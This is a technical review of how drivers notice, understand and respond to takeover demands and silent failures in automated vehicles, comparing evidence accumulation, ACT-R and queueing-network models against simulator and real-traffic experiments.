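The researchers compared two explanations for the delay, building each into an evidence accumulation model. In the first, drivers expect some looming because even a working system lets the gap shrink a little when the van brakes. They respond only to looming beyond that. In the second, monitoring the system makes drivers less alert, so evidence builds up more slowly. The second model fitted the spread of braking times slightly better, but only after the researchers adjusted it to the failure data. The first predicted the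 average delay using values already fitted to ordinary cruise control. The difference matters to designers because better instruction might correct a driver's expectations but would not keep a bored driver alert.

Before fitting anything to this experiment's data, Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues had predicted braking times from five earlier studies. The predictions were 0.7 to 0.9 seconds too long. The braking surprised drivers in the earlier studies, whereas the new participants experienced it repeatedly, so their times are probably too short to represent responses to an unexpected failure.

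Looming helps little if the steering fails, because the cue is then the car's drift across the lane. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) had simulator drivers supervise a car on a bend while its steering developed errors of different sizes. For each extra second before the car would leave the lane, drivers took 0.64 seconds longer to respond. That figure would be zero if drivers had a fixed reaction time, and one second if they waited until a fixed safety margin remained. The result is consistent with drivers adding up the small errors they see over time. It is more than double the 0.27 seconds per extra second found across takeover experiments, so a gentler failure may improve safety less than a designer would expect.

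The Safe-D researchers compared silent failures with failures that triggered an alert. In their simulator, 64 drivers supervised a car in a three-vehicle platoon at 65 mph (105 km/h), one second behind the vehicle in front. That vehicle then either braked or changed lanes to reveal a stalled car. Half the drivers received a sound and a visual alert, and the other half received neither.

The alert had no statistically significant effect on takeover time or on how close drivers came to a collision, although the median driver was slower in every silent condition. This conflicts with the review by McDonald and colleagues, which listed silent failures among the main influences on takeover time. The most likely explanation is that the drivers hardly needed the alert, because the experimenters had told them to keep their hands on the wheel and stay focused on the drive. McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues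 call the result a "best case scenario" for silent failures. They also excluded 11 drives that ended in crashes, which removed some of the worst responses. The study is therefore weak evidence about how much an alert helps a driver who is reading a phone.

The urgency of the situation did affect takeover time, and looming-based models have an advantage in predicting this effect. At 65 mph, a one-second gap is 29 m. If the vehicle in front brakes at 5 m/s² and the automation holds its speed, the ratio of closing speed to distance, *v*/*d*, reaches 0.2 per second after about 1.1 seconds, compared with about 2.4 seconds if the vehicle brakes at 2 m/s². A looming-based model therefore predicts later braking in the gentler case without any change to its settings, while a model that draws reaction times from one fixed distribution predicts the same times in both cases.

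McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues fitted both kinds of model to the drivers' braking times. They measured the mismatch between predicted and observed distributions with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two match exactly. The divergence was 0.06 for the looming accumulation model and 0.15 for a lognormal distribution of reaction times. The looming model had a slight advantage in this comparison because it had three adjustable values and the lognormal had only two, and the researchers describe no test of either model on new drivers. But the same pattern appears in the experiments on key presses, cruise control and steering, which makes it less likely that the looming model fitted better by chance.

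### What perception models take for granted

Every model of noticing applies only if the driver can sense the signal. A driver wearing headphones may not hear a tone, and a sleeping driver cannot see looming. Mole and colleagues point out that a purely visual alert outside the driver's field of view effectively turns an alerted failure into a silent one. A designer who relies on a model of alerted takeovers should therefore check that the alert would reach a driver in any posture and during any activity that the system permits.

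The models also assume that the person can tell the alert from others. In one model that McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues review, drivers respond immediately to a transition demand if they correctly understand what the system is doing. But a driver may hear a chime and mistake it for a seat-belt reminder, and several alerts may sound at once in a cockpit. A detection time cannot represent this mistake, so the model would need a separate probability that the person identifies the alert correctly.

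Finally, the hazard has to be visible. Looming helps only once the driver has a line of sight to the hazard, which fog, a bend or the vehicle in front can block. In the more urgent version of the Safe-D stalled-car scenario, the car came into view 5 seconds before contact. A driver at 65 mph who can brake at 6 m/s² then has about 2.6 seconds to start braking, however carefully they were watching beforehand. Some failures have no visible sign at first. If adaptive cruise control stops working on an empty road, the driver has nothing to notice until the next slow vehicle appears, so the time budget has to start then.

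## Understanding the situation again

A driver who has noticed a lorry ahead may still not know which lane it is in, or whether a van is coming up behind in the next lane. Knowing these things is part of situation awareness. The best-known account of it, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three levels, which are unrelated to SAE International's levels of automation. Perception means seeing the van in the mirror, comprehension means realising that it blocks the way around the lorry, and projection means expecting it to have passed in two seconds.

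### Separating awareness from performance

Accident reports often say that an operator "lost situation awareness". In *The danger of losing situation awareness*, Dekker (2015) repeats the psychologist John Flach's warning that such explanations can be circular. The operator supposedly acted wrongly because they lost awareness, but the wrong action may be the only evidence that they lost it. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004) had made a similar complaint about complacency in *Human factors and folk models*, arguing that such "folk models" replace one label with another and cannot be proved wrong.

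Endsley replied in *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015) that the critics had misunderstood the model. Wickens also defended the concept in *Situation Awareness* (2015), and distinguished awareness from decisions and actions. A driver can understand the traffic and still choose badly, or misread it and still avoid an accident. Researchers can avoid the circularity by measuring awareness separately from the driver's performance.

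The most widely used method of measuring situation awareness, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, interrupts a simulation by blanking the screens. The participant then answers questions about the scene, such as where the other cars were. *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, 2020), a doctoral thesis at Delft University of Technology, cites several studies in which the scores correlated with performance. Critics object that the technique relies heavily on memory. Lu excluded two people from a similar test because they used their hands and fingers as memory aids.

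### What drivers recover first

In that test, 34 people watched animated clips of a three-lane motorway from the driver's seat. Each clip lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and showed four or six other cars, some visible only in the mirrors. Afterwards, participants placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster, or moving at the same speed.

| What participants reproduced | Viewing time after which accuracy levelled off |
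|---|---|
| Which lane the cars were in | About 3 s |
| How many cars there were | About 7 s |
| Where the cars were | About 12 s |
| How fast the cars were going | Still improving at 20 s |

People probably work out speed last because they have to infer it from changes in position, which means first finding the cars and then tracking them. The eye-tracking data fit this explanation, since participants glanced at the mirrors less often as a clip went on.

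The 7-second figure is less certain than the others. Counts improved between 7 and 12 seconds almost as consistently as between 1 and 3 seconds, and the difference between 7 and 20 seconds narrowly missed a strict threshold for statistical significance. Real drivers may also need longer, because the participants were young people at an engineering university, none of them had to break off another task, and the cars in the clips never braked or changed lanes. Participants who felt short of time did not reproduce the traffic significantly less accurately, so asking drivers whether they have had enough time would not reliably show how long they need.

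### Right decisions from wrong pictures

Lu then tested whether a better picture of the traffic leads to better decisions. In some of the new clips, the car in front braked to a stop about 20 m ahead, too close to avoid by braking from 100 km/h. The 32 participants chose whether to swerve left, swerve right, only brake or leave the automation in control, and then reconstructed the scene.

The hazard made little difference to the reconstructions, except in the 1-second clips. By the end of those, 10% of participants were looking in the rear-view mirror, compared with 48% when there was no hazard. In clips of 3 to 9 seconds, participants chose correctly about 95% of the time without a hazard and 75 to 80% of the time with one. Longer hazard clips did not significantly improve their choices, perhaps because it became clear only near the end which lanes were blocked.

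People who reconstructed the traffic well were not much better at deciding what to do. Across participants, decision accuracy was almost uncorrelated with errors in the number or position of cars, and moderately correlated (−0.43) with errors in speed. Participants correctly swerved into a free left lane in 99 cases, but in 42% of these their reconstruction then included a car in that lane within 10 m of their own.

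This partly supports Endsley and Wickens, because researchers can measure awareness separately from performance. But it also suggests that a high awareness score does not reliably predict a good takeover. The test may explain part of this gap, because it asks about every car on the road, including many that do not affect the decision. Participants may also have forgotten details while reconstructing the scene, or acted on habits such as overtaking on the left.

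### How ACT-R represents thinking

A model of comprehension needs to describe how the picture builds up, as well as how long it takes. One way is to use a cognitive architecture, a general simulation of the mind to which researchers add knowledge of a particular task. ACT-R, by the psychologist John Anderson and colleagues, is among the best known. It has four main parts:

- **Modules** handle separate jobs, such as seeing, hearing, moving the hands, remembering facts and keeping track of the current goal.
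- **Buffers** connect the modules to the rest of the system. Each holds one small packet of information, called a chunk, such as "car in the right lane".
- **Production rules** have the form "if the buffers contain this, do that". Only one rule can fire at a time, and each normally takes 50 milliseconds.
- **Memory activation** determines how quickly a stored fact comes to mind. It rises each time the person uses the fact and fades in between.

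In its basic form, the activation of a fact is

activation = ln(*t*₁^−0.5 + *t*₂^−0.5 + …)

where each *t* is the time since one earlier use. ACT-R can also add a boost from the current context and some random noise. Retrieval time is proportional to e^−activation, so for a fact used only once it grows with the square root of the time since then. A driver who had seen the takeover symbol once, four days ago, would take about ten times as long to recall its meaning as one who had seen it an hour ago. If activation falls below a threshold, retrieval fails.

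### A simulated driver rebuilds the picture

*A Cognitive Model to Anticipate Variations of Situation Awareness and Attention* (Scharfe-Scherf, Wiese and Russwinkel, 2022) uses ACT-R to simulate a driver who is busy with another task when a transition demand appears. It replaces ACT-R's standard vision module with one based on SEEV, the model of visual attention described earlier. The demand is highly salient, so it draws the simulated driver's gaze away from the task.

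The simulated driver moves a hand to the wheel, takes over, looks ahead and immediately brakes or accelerates. It starts to fill in a chunk that records which lanes are occupied only after this. For example, one rule applies if the goal is to choose a manoeuvre, the right lane is marked as unchecked and a car is visible there. It records the car and lowers the priority of looking at that lane again.

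If there is a car ahead, the simulated driver looks at it twice and compares the distances. If the gap is shrinking, it decides to overtake on the left. Otherwise, it checks the right lane and moves over if that lane is free, as German law requires, or stays in its lane if not. Before changing lanes, it checks the mirror, looks over its shoulder or does both. The choice is random, to represent different habits.

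The researchers compared the simulation with 20 people who drove each of six scenarios three times in a simulator. The table shows the mean time to the first decision about a manoeuvre, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Best manoeuvre | Traffic | Drivers | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move right | Simple | 5.06 s (2.07) | 4.92 s (0.50) |
| Move right | Complex | 5.34 s (2.23) | 9.20 s (1.40) |
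| Follow | Simple | 5.09 s (1.79) | 5.94 s (0.42) |
| Follow | Complex | 5.11 s (3.13) | 5.95 s (0.43) |
| Move left | Simple | 4.84 s (1.73) | 4.63 s (0.76) |
| Move left | Complex | 5.69 s (3.11) | 4.63 s (0.72) |

The model's mean response times are within about a second of the drivers' in five scenarios, but nearly 4 seconds too long in the sixth. Its response times vary too little in every scenario. For example, when following was the best choice in complex traffic, the slowest driver took 23.5 seconds to respond, while the slowest simulated driver took 7.1 seconds. The model is therefore unsuitable for estimating how many people will respond very late.

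The model also made 42 wrong decisions in 360 takeovers, compared with the drivers' 13. Most of the model's errors came from missing a vehicle or from braking or accelerating too much at the start, while the drivers' errors mostly came from feeling overwhelmed and braking hard. Scharfe-Scherf and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated driver cannot revise a decision, does not learn and has no projection stage. It can detect that a gap is shrinking but cannot predict that another car is about to pull out.

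High correlations can make such models look better than they are. *Towards a Cognitive Model of the Takeover in Highly Automated Driving* (Scharfe and Russwinkel, 2019) tested an earlier version against 14 people in real traffic, in a car that a hidden co-driver controlled. The median times of four steps, from looking at the takeover demand to looking at the road, had a correlation of 0.95 between model and drivers. But the model reached the last step in 1.02 seconds, while the drivers took 2.28. A model with four equally spaced steps would have given a correlation of about 0.9, so the result mainly confirms that the model had the steps in the right order.

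### When the driver is wrong about the automation

Drivers also need to understand what the automation is doing and what it will leave them to do. Another of Lu's experiments shows how they can misunderstand this even when they are watching the road. In a simulator, 38 people played games on a tablet while the car drove towards zebra crossings at 50 km/h. If pedestrians stepped out, the car issued a transition demand 5 seconds before it would hit them. In one version, it also issued a monitoring request 12 seconds before every crossing, asking the driver to watch the road without taking over.

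With the monitoring request, drivers were looking at the road at the moment of the demand in 61 of 68 cases, compared with 15 of 67 without it, and they braked 0.44 seconds sooner on average. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², that takes a further 13 km/h off the car's speed. Drivers hardly ever braked when there were no pedestrians, and 31 of the 38 preferred the version with the request. Part of the benefit may come from having 7 more seconds of warning, but a car could use a map of crossings to give that warning before its sensors can detect any pedestrians.

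In a final drive, the system issued the monitoring request but not the demand. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians even though their eyes were on the road and their hands were on the wheel. They said afterwards that they had relied on the demand, although the instructions had warned that it would come only if the system detected the danger. With so few drivers, the true share who would crash this way could be from about 2% to 21%.

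Mode confusion occurs when a person is wrong about what the automation is doing. Analysts can describe it with two state machines, one for the automation and one for what the driver believes about it. Each state machine lists the possible states and the events that cause changes between them. For example, a hypothetical car might stop steering without an alert when the lane markings fade, while its driver thinks the system is either fully on or off.

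| Event | Actual state | State in the driver's mind | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver presses the button | Steering and speed control | On | Yes |
| Lane markings fade | Speed control only | On | No: nobody is steering |
| Driver brakes | Off | Off | Yes |

The analyst runs both machines through the same events and looks for any reachable pair of states in which the driver's duties differ. Model checking can automate this search. The driver's machine can be simpler than the real one if it omits only differences that do not affect the driver's duties. But here it merges two states that differ in who must steer.

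The three drivers who hit the pedestrians had a related misunderstanding. They were right that the car was driving itself, but their mental state machine had a transition from "pedestrians appear" to "the car issues a demand" that the real car did not always follow.

The method depends on knowing what drivers believe. An analyst can draw the driver's machine from the manual, but a driver who has never read it may believe something quite different. The comparison also does not show how long a driver will stay confused. In the example, the driver might notice within seconds that the car is drifting.

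### Acting before understanding

People often make their first input before they fully understand the situation. In the real-traffic test by Scharfe and Russwinkel, drivers put their hands on the wheel after a median of 1.32 seconds but did not look at the road until 2.28 seconds. Takeovers also take around 3 seconds on average, while Delft participants needed 12 seconds to locate the surrounding cars.

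A strictly sequential model, in which the driver acts only after understanding the situation, predicts the first input too late. If a researcher adjusts the model to match measured takeover times, it allows only 2 or 3 seconds for comprehension, treats the driver as fully informed after that, and so overestimates the quality of the takeover.

A better approach gives each action its own information requirements. Holding the wheel requires almost no knowledge of the traffic, while a lane change requires knowing whether there is a gap and how fast the cars behind are approaching. An early action can also give the driver more time to understand the situation. In the lorry example, 3 seconds of light braking leave the car 5.4 seconds from the lorry at its new speed, compared with 4 seconds if the driver had not braked.

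But braking first is not always enough. In the Delft clips where only one lane offered an escape, participants chose wrongly 62 times, and in 50 of those cases they chose only to brake. Braking would have made the collision less severe but could not have prevented it.

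## Deciding when and how to act

A driver who has begun to understand the scene still has to choose a manoeuvre and when to start it, trading speed against accuracy. Evidence accumulation models, which describe how people detect looming, also describe this trade-off. *Knowing When to Move* (Bontje, van Waveren and colleagues, 2026) reviews 28 publications that apply such models to drivers and pedestrians. The review excludes takeovers, so most of the support for these models comes from people who were already in control of their own movements.

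### The model in full

The most common version, the drift-diffusion model, tracks a single quantity, *x*, which is the evidence for acting that the driver has gathered so far. Over a short interval d*t*, it changes by

d*x* = *v* d*t* + *s* d*W*

Here d*W* is random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of d*t*. The driver commits to acting when *x* first reaches a threshold, *a*.

| Part of the model | What it stands for in a takeover |
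|---|---|
| Drift, *v* | How strongly the scene calls for action, for example through looming |
| Noise, *s* | Moment-to-moment variation in what the driver sees and how they weigh it |
| Threshold, *a* | How much evidence the driver wants before acting |
| Starting point | What the driver already knew or expected when the demand came |
| Non-decision time | Taking in the alert beforehand, and moving a hand or foot afterwards |

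Dinparastdjadid suggests that the starting point could represent the driver's situation awareness at the time of the demand. But Bontje and colleagues point out that, with a single threshold, a driver who starts closer to the threshold is indistinguishable from one who needs less evidence. The formulas here therefore use a starting point of zero.

Suppose the drift is constant and the driver decides after *T* seconds. At that moment *a* = *vT* + *sW*, where *W* is the total noise so far. The noise averages zero, so the mean of *T* is *a*/*v*. The average of *W*² equals the mean of *T*, so *v*² times the variance of *T* equals *s*² times *a*/*v*. This gives

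mean = *a*/*v*  variance = *as*²/*v*³

The table works through three invented drivers, all with *s* = 0.3. The last column uses the 7.5-second time budget from the lorry example.

| Driver | *a* | *v* | Mean | Standard deviation | Decisions slower than 7.5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 0.5 | 2 s | 0.85 s | About 1 in 6,000 |
| Weaker evidence | 1 | 0.25 | 4 s | 2.4 s | About 1 in 12 |
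| More caution | 2 | 0.5 | 4 s | 1.2 s | About 1 in 90 |

Halving the drift doubles the mean decision time but nearly triples its standard deviation. The slowest 1% of decisions then take more than 12.4 seconds, up from 4.7. A hazard that is hard to see, such as an unlit vehicle at night, could therefore do far more harm than its effect on the mean decision time suggests.

Doubling the threshold also gives a mean of 4 seconds, but with half the spread. The main reason to fit a whole distribution rather than an average is that the spread can be a clue to why drivers are slow. Better lighting or a more informative display might help drivers who lack evidence, but would do less for those who have plenty and still hesitate.

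The formulas apply only when the drift *v* is constant. In traffic the evidence usually grows as a gap closes, so researchers let *v* change over time and simulate the process instead.

### Thresholds that fall as time runs out

*Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, by Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula, found that the amount of evidence drivers want before deciding whether to turn left across traffic depends on how much time they have left. A constant threshold does not allow for this. In a simulator, 16 drivers stopped at junctions, and each time an oncoming car appeared 90, 120 or 150 m away that would arrive in 4, 5 or 6 seconds. Drivers turned in front of it in 47% of the 1,878 turns analysed, and did so more often when it was further away or would take longer to arrive.

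When drivers did go, they took longer to press the accelerator if the car would take longer to arrive. A constant threshold predicts the opposite, because a long gap is strong evidence for going and should bring *x* to the threshold sooner. The researchers therefore let both the drift and the threshold depend on the time *g* until the car arrives:

drift = *α*(*g* + *βd* − *θ*)

threshold = *b* / (1 + e^(−*k*(*g* − *τ*)))

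where *d* is the distance to the car and the Greek letters, *b* and *k* are values to fit. The driver goes if the evidence rises to the threshold and waits if it falls to the same distance below zero. The drift favours going as long as *g* + *βd* exceeds the critical value *θ*. With invented values of *k* = 1 and *τ* = 4 seconds, the threshold is 88% of *b* when the car is 6 seconds away, 50% at 4 seconds and 12% at 2 seconds. A driver facing a short gap settles for less evidence and decides sooner.

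To check that the model had not overfitted the data, Zgonnikov and colleagues left out each of the nine combinations of distance and arrival time in turn, fitted the model to the other eight and predicted the one left out. The predictions were close to the drivers' average choices and response times, though not as close as when the model was fitted to all nine. The largest error in response time was for a car 150 m away that would arrive in 4 seconds, travelling at 135 km/h. Two versions of the model with constant thresholds matched the choices equally well but did not reproduce the link between response time and arrival time.

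This cross-validation is better evidence than a good fit, but the held-out cases involved the same drivers at the same kind of junction, and the predictions were for the group average. The model also had no response times for decisions to wait, because a driver who decides to wait does nothing the simulator can record.

*In the driver's mind* (Mohammad, Farah and Zgonnikov, 2024) reports an experiment in which 30 drivers pulled out from behind a slow car to see whether they could pass it before an oncoming car arrived. Accelerating marked a decision to overtake, and the peak of the swerve marked a decision to drop back. In the best model, the starting point depended on the driver's speed, so that faster drivers began closer to a decision to overtake. Adding a falling threshold did not improve the fit.

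Bontje and colleagues report similarly mixed results elsewhere, including a later left-turn experiment in which a constant threshold did as well as a falling one. They also report two studies in which people needed the least evidence at intermediate arrival times, which a steadily falling threshold cannot produce. Modellers should therefore test a falling threshold for each task instead of assuming one.

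### Accumulation models of takeovers

A transition demand creates a deadline even if the road ahead looks clear. Some drivers in Dinparastdjadid's simulator study took over before the vehicle ahead was looming fast enough for people to detect, especially with a 9-second time budget. A model with looming as its only evidence and a constant threshold would keep these drivers waiting. Dinparastdjadid's solution was a threshold that starts at 1 when the demand sounds and falls steadily:

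threshold = 1 − *rt*

If *r* is 0.25 per second, the threshold reaches zero after 4 seconds, and the simulated driver acts by then even if nothing is looming.

Dinparastdjadid fitted this model to 235 takeovers in which the vehicle ahead either was slow or changed lanes to reveal a stopped car. The simulated takeover times resembled the real ones for the slow vehicle but were too short for the stopped car, possibly because people need time to start using new evidence when a scene suddenly changes, and the model has no such delay. If so, the model underestimates takeover times for sudden hazards, which leave drivers the least time to respond.

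In *Modeling takeover decisions in driving automation*, Sheng, Wu and colleagues aimed to separate the influences of the road, the driver and the system. They recruited 64 drivers in China, half of them novices with less than a year's experience. Before driving, half of each group read that the automation had needed two human interventions in 1,000 km of testing, and the other half read that it had needed nine, although the system was identical. Each driver took over eight times, after a tone sounded 150 m before roadworks, at 40 or 100 km/h, by day or night, and with streetlights 10 or 30 m apart. Closer streetlights make the scene appear to move past faster.

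| Condition | Parameter that could change | Fitted result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h instead of 40 | Drift | Higher |
| Streetlights 10 m apart instead of 30 | Drift | Higher |
| Day instead of night | Drift | Slightly lower |
| Experienced driver instead of novice | Initial threshold | Higher by 0.20 (95% interval 0.02 to 0.37), from a baseline of 2.87 |
| Description of a reliable system instead of an unreliable one | Non-decision time | Longer by 0.34 s (95% interval 0.10 to 0.54) |

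The fitted threshold also fell during each takeover, from 2.87 to about 1.8 after two seconds. The last row of the table matters most for safety and suggests that a few sentences about reliability can delay a driver by a third of a second, in which a car at 100 km/h travels more than 9 m.

Sheng and colleagues decided in advance, based on earlier theory, which parameter each condition could change, so the table does not show that experience works through caution or reliability through non-decision time. If experience had affected the drift instead, the effect would have appeared in their main model as a change in the threshold. They also tested a version that put every influence into the drift, and it fitted worse, with an average error of 0.216 seconds compared with 0.076 for the main model. That result counts against only one of many alternatives.

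Drift may have been higher at higher speeds partly simply because drivers had less time. The tone always came 150 m before the roadworks, which left drivers 13.5 seconds at 40 km/h but only 5.4 seconds at 100 km/h, and people take over sooner when they have less time. Drift also depended on drivers' ratings of how risky each drive felt, but speed, streetlights and lighting had no statistically significant effect on those ratings.

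The small error of 0.076 seconds also calls for caution, because the researchers measured it on the same takeovers they used to fit the model. Three machine-learning models tested on held-out takeovers had errors of about 0.7 seconds. But even a drift-diffusion model that ignored every condition had an error of only 0.25 seconds. That model predicts the same time for everyone, so its error would barely rise on held-out data, and the machine-learning models should have had errors close to that. The drift-diffusion and machine-learning errors are therefore probably not comparable.

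### Brake, steer, both or nothing

A driver who can either brake or steer needs a model with more than one outcome. The simplest extension puts one threshold above the starting point and another below it, so that evidence for steering raises *x* and evidence for braking lowers it. If both thresholds are a distance *a* from the start, the probability of steering is

*P*(steer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2*av*/*s*²))

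Suppose steering is the right choice and, with invented values, *v* = 0.5 and *s* = 1. With the thresholds at a distance of 1, the driver correctly steers 73% of the time and decides in 0.9 seconds on average. Moving the thresholds out to 2 raises accuracy to 88% but lengthens the average decision to 3 seconds. The model can represent habit as a shift in the starting point. With no evidence either way, a driver who starts 40% of the way from the midpoint to the steering threshold will steer 70% of the time.

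Li, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Human Decision-Making in High-Risk Driving Scenarios*, applied this form to the responses of 54 drivers in a simulated emergency. The car in front braked at 8 m/s² from 40 m ahead while another car occupied the lane to the left. In their model, the drift depends on the driver's initial speed and the gaps to both cars. Bontje and colleagues report that drivers braked faster at higher speeds, and that the model reproduced this only if it included both cars and let speed shift the starting point. A model that includes only the hazard straight ahead can therefore miss part of what shapes the response.

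In a model with two thresholds the decision ends at whichever one *x* reaches, so it cannot represent a driver who does both. Dinparastdjadid found that drivers often braked and steered in quick succession, particularly when a stopped car appeared and time was short. The dissertation's model therefore gives braking and steering an accumulator each. Both use looming as evidence but weight it differently:

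braking weight = e^(−|1/*τ* + *M*|)  steering weight = 1 − braking weight

where *τ* is the time to contact and *M* covers everything else that favours one action, such as a car in the next lane. With *M* = 0, braking has a weight of 0.82 when contact is 5 seconds away and 0.37 when it is 1 second away. Steering becomes the stronger of the two at about 1.4 seconds, when braking alone may no longer prevent a collision.

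This model matched the driver's first action, braking or steering, in 96% of simulations. Dinparastdjadid fitted the model separately to each takeover and used the driver's actual choice as one of the targets. The 96% figure therefore shows that the model can reproduce either action, but it is little evidence of whether the model could predict what a new driver would do.

Separate accumulators extend easily to more options, such as steering left, steering right or leaving the automation in control. The driver takes whichever option reaches its threshold first. But if the accumulators are independent, two equally attractive options produce a faster response than one, because either can finish first. When a single *x* tracks the difference in evidence between the options, equally strong evidence cancels out and the response is slowest. Takeover times peak in moderately dense traffic, where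 drivers may struggle to tell whether they can change lanes. This finding fits the single accumulator better, although separate accumulators that inhibit one another could also produce the delay.

Only one of the 28 publications in the review by Bontje and colleagues compared these designs directly, in a study of left turns. Drivers' choices and response times did not show which design was better, but their ratings of their own confidence favoured a single accumulator that keeps gathering evidence after the decision.

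A driver who does nothing may have decided to wait or may not have decided at all. A driver turning left can choose to wait, so waiting has its own threshold. A driver who sleeps through a transition demand has made no decision, and most of these models cannot represent that. If the threshold falls to zero, or the drift stays positive, every simulated driver acts eventually. To account for drivers who never respond, an analyst has to add a separate probability that accumulation never begins.

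### When a good fit misleads

Different parameter values can produce the same behaviour. In the basic model, multiplying *a*, *v* and *s* by the same number leaves every response time unchanged. This is harmless because researchers fix one of the three. More seriously, Dinparastdjadid reproduced a single takeover with two quite different sets of values. The driver started with little evidence and the threshold fell quickly in one set, while the driver started with more evidence and the threshold fell slowly in the other. If the starting point represents situation awareness, the same takeover supports opposite conclusions about what the driver knew.

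This does not matter for predicting response times under similar conditions, since both sets of values give the same predictions, but it does matter when someone bases advice on a parameter. Sheng and colleagues, for example, suggest training novices to adjust how much evidence they require, because the novices had lower fitted thresholds. That advice depends on whether the earlier decision to link experience to the threshold was right.

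Extra measurements during takeovers, such as recordings of brain activity, could help to distinguish caution from weak evidence. Bontje and colleagues describe a study in which mental load appeared to weaken pedestrians' response to evidence, and recordings of brain activity supported this interpretation.

Another objection is that the approach comes from laboratory tasks that are much simpler than driving. In a typical task, participants see a constant stimulus that starts at a known moment, and they press one of two keys. On the road, the evidence keeps changing, and it may be unclear when the decision began. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) points out that many takeovers from Level 2 systems happen without any demand to take over. The study therefore times drivers' actions relative to when the automation disengaged, which may be well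 after the driver began to decide.

Modellers can handle changing evidence by letting the drift vary, and an unclear start by running the accumulator continuously inside a larger simulation. Accumulation models also have some support from real emergencies. According to Bontje and colleagues, two analyses of recorded crashes and near-crashes found that drivers' response times depended on how quickly the situation became critical, as these models predict, although neither analysis fitted an accumulation model to the recordings.

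The same review found that five of seven comparisons favoured accumulation over a fixed perceptual threshold. This support is weaker than it sounds because two of the five used the same data and the other three share an author with the review.

A model that fits one hazard well may fail on another. In *Understanding driver cognition and decision-making behaviors in high-risk scenarios* (2025), Huang, Li and colleagues extended the emergency model to cars that cut in. Bontje and colleagues report that the model captured drivers' choices to steer when the car in front braked but not when a car cut in, even though it was fitted separately to each situation. In pedestrian research, when researchers reused a crossing model without refitting it, it matched fewer conditions than a simpler model with a perceptual threshold.

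Some models do transfer to new data. A 2026 model of collision avoidance, which combines accumulation with a broader account of how drivers plan, largely matched data from intersections without retuning. But only ten of the 28 publications tested an accumulation model on data it had not been fitted to. Half of them fitted a single set of values to everyone, which can hide differences between people. For example, a few drivers who are always slow can produce the same pooled times as a group in which everyone is occasionally slow.

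A tougher test for takeovers would be to fit the model to drivers approaching a slow vehicle, then use the same parameter values to predict how they respond when a stopped vehicle suddenly comes into view. Dinparastdjadid's data include both situations, but the model was fitted to each takeover separately, so there was no prediction to check.

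## Simulating a whole takeover

Most of the models described so far cover one stage of a takeover and take the others as given. A designer who wants to know whether a driver will avoid the lorry has to combine these models, because each stage affects the next. A driver who notices the alert late has a smaller gap left when they start deciding what to do, and a driver who brakes changes how fast the lorry looms.

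Three families of models simulate a whole takeover. Queueing networks add up the time information takes to pass through the mind. Active inference models treat the driver as acting on uncertain beliefs. Models of bounded rationality train a simulated driver by trial and error, then limit what it can see and how fast it can act.

### Queueing networks

A queueing network represents the mind as a set of servers. Each server does one job, such as hearing, judging or moving a hand, and takes a certain time to process each item of information. If two tasks need the same server at once, one has to wait. This would explain why a driver busy with another task takes over more slowly.

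QN-ACTR combines such a network with ACT-R, the cognitive architecture described earlier. In *Modeling Driver Take-Over Reaction Time and Emergency Response Time*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2019) wrote production rules for a driver's skills and knowledge and connected the model to a driving simulator program. The model takes the alert, the road scene and any secondary task as input and predicts a reaction time. They compared its predictions with data from drivers who took over during a visual or auditory task, and with emergency responses in manual driving.

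The model explained 96% of the variance in reaction times, even though none of its parameters were adjusted to fit the human data. Its typical error (root mean square) was 0.5 seconds, or 9% on average.

A prediction made without tuning is much better evidence than a fit, because the model has not been adjusted to quirks in the data. But researchers also choose the production rules. A simulated driver who puts a phone down before looking up will be slower than one who does both at once, and a researcher who knows roughly how long people take could pick the rule that gives the right time without changing any parameters. Deng and colleagues claim only that their rules are plausible. The 96% also pools takeovers with manual emergencies. If people respond much faster in one than in the other, a model can score well mainly by predicting that difference.

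### What a 97% fit means

Drivers approaching a planned motorway exit have time to finish a game before taking over, so models of emergency takeovers do not suit this situation. Tan and Zhang's *A Computational Cognitive Model of Driver Response Time* therefore models takeovers with 16, 30, 45 or 60 seconds' notice. In the experiment, ten people played a smartphone game while a simulated car drove itself. A voice announced the exit, and they pressed a button to take over when they thought it necessary.

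The model uses a related architecture, the Queueing Network-Model Human Processor, which produces equations instead of a simulation. It divides the takeover time into three parts:

takeover time = time to look up + time spent switching between game and road + time to act on what the driver sees

For the first part, the alert passes through servers for hearing (42 milliseconds each), thinking (18) and movement (24), and shifting the eyes takes another 135. An immediate response takes 0.35 seconds in total. A driver absorbed in the game may take a longer route, which adds a deliberate delay:

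delay = *ε* × (notice given − threshold)

The threshold is how many seconds before the exit the driver wants to be in control, and *ε* is fitted to the data. The probability of taking the longer route is the average of the driver's trust in the system and the share of time they spent looking at the game.

Once the driver has looked up, the model moves in one-second steps between watching the road, playing the game and taking over. The probability of taking over rises with the time *t* since the first look at the road:

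*P*(take over) = (*t* / (notice given − time to look up − threshold))²

Suppose a driver gets 60 seconds' notice, looks up after 16 seconds and has a threshold of 20 seconds. Twelve seconds after the driver looks up, the probability is 25%. It reaches 100% after another 12 seconds, when 20 seconds remain.

In this example, nearly all of the 16 seconds before the driver looks up comes from the deliberate delay, with *ε* at about 0.4. The servers on the longer route add less than 0.4 seconds. The prediction therefore depends mostly on a fitted number and very little on the detailed model of the mind. The equations also leave out waiting times, although queues distinguish this family of models from others.

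Tan and Zhang fitted the model to three takeovers from each person and used it to predict that person's fourth. The reported 97% is the share of variance the model explained in this test, not the share of takeovers it predicted correctly. Its typical error was 3.02 seconds, which is longer than the average emergency takeover but tolerable when the driver has a minute to take over.

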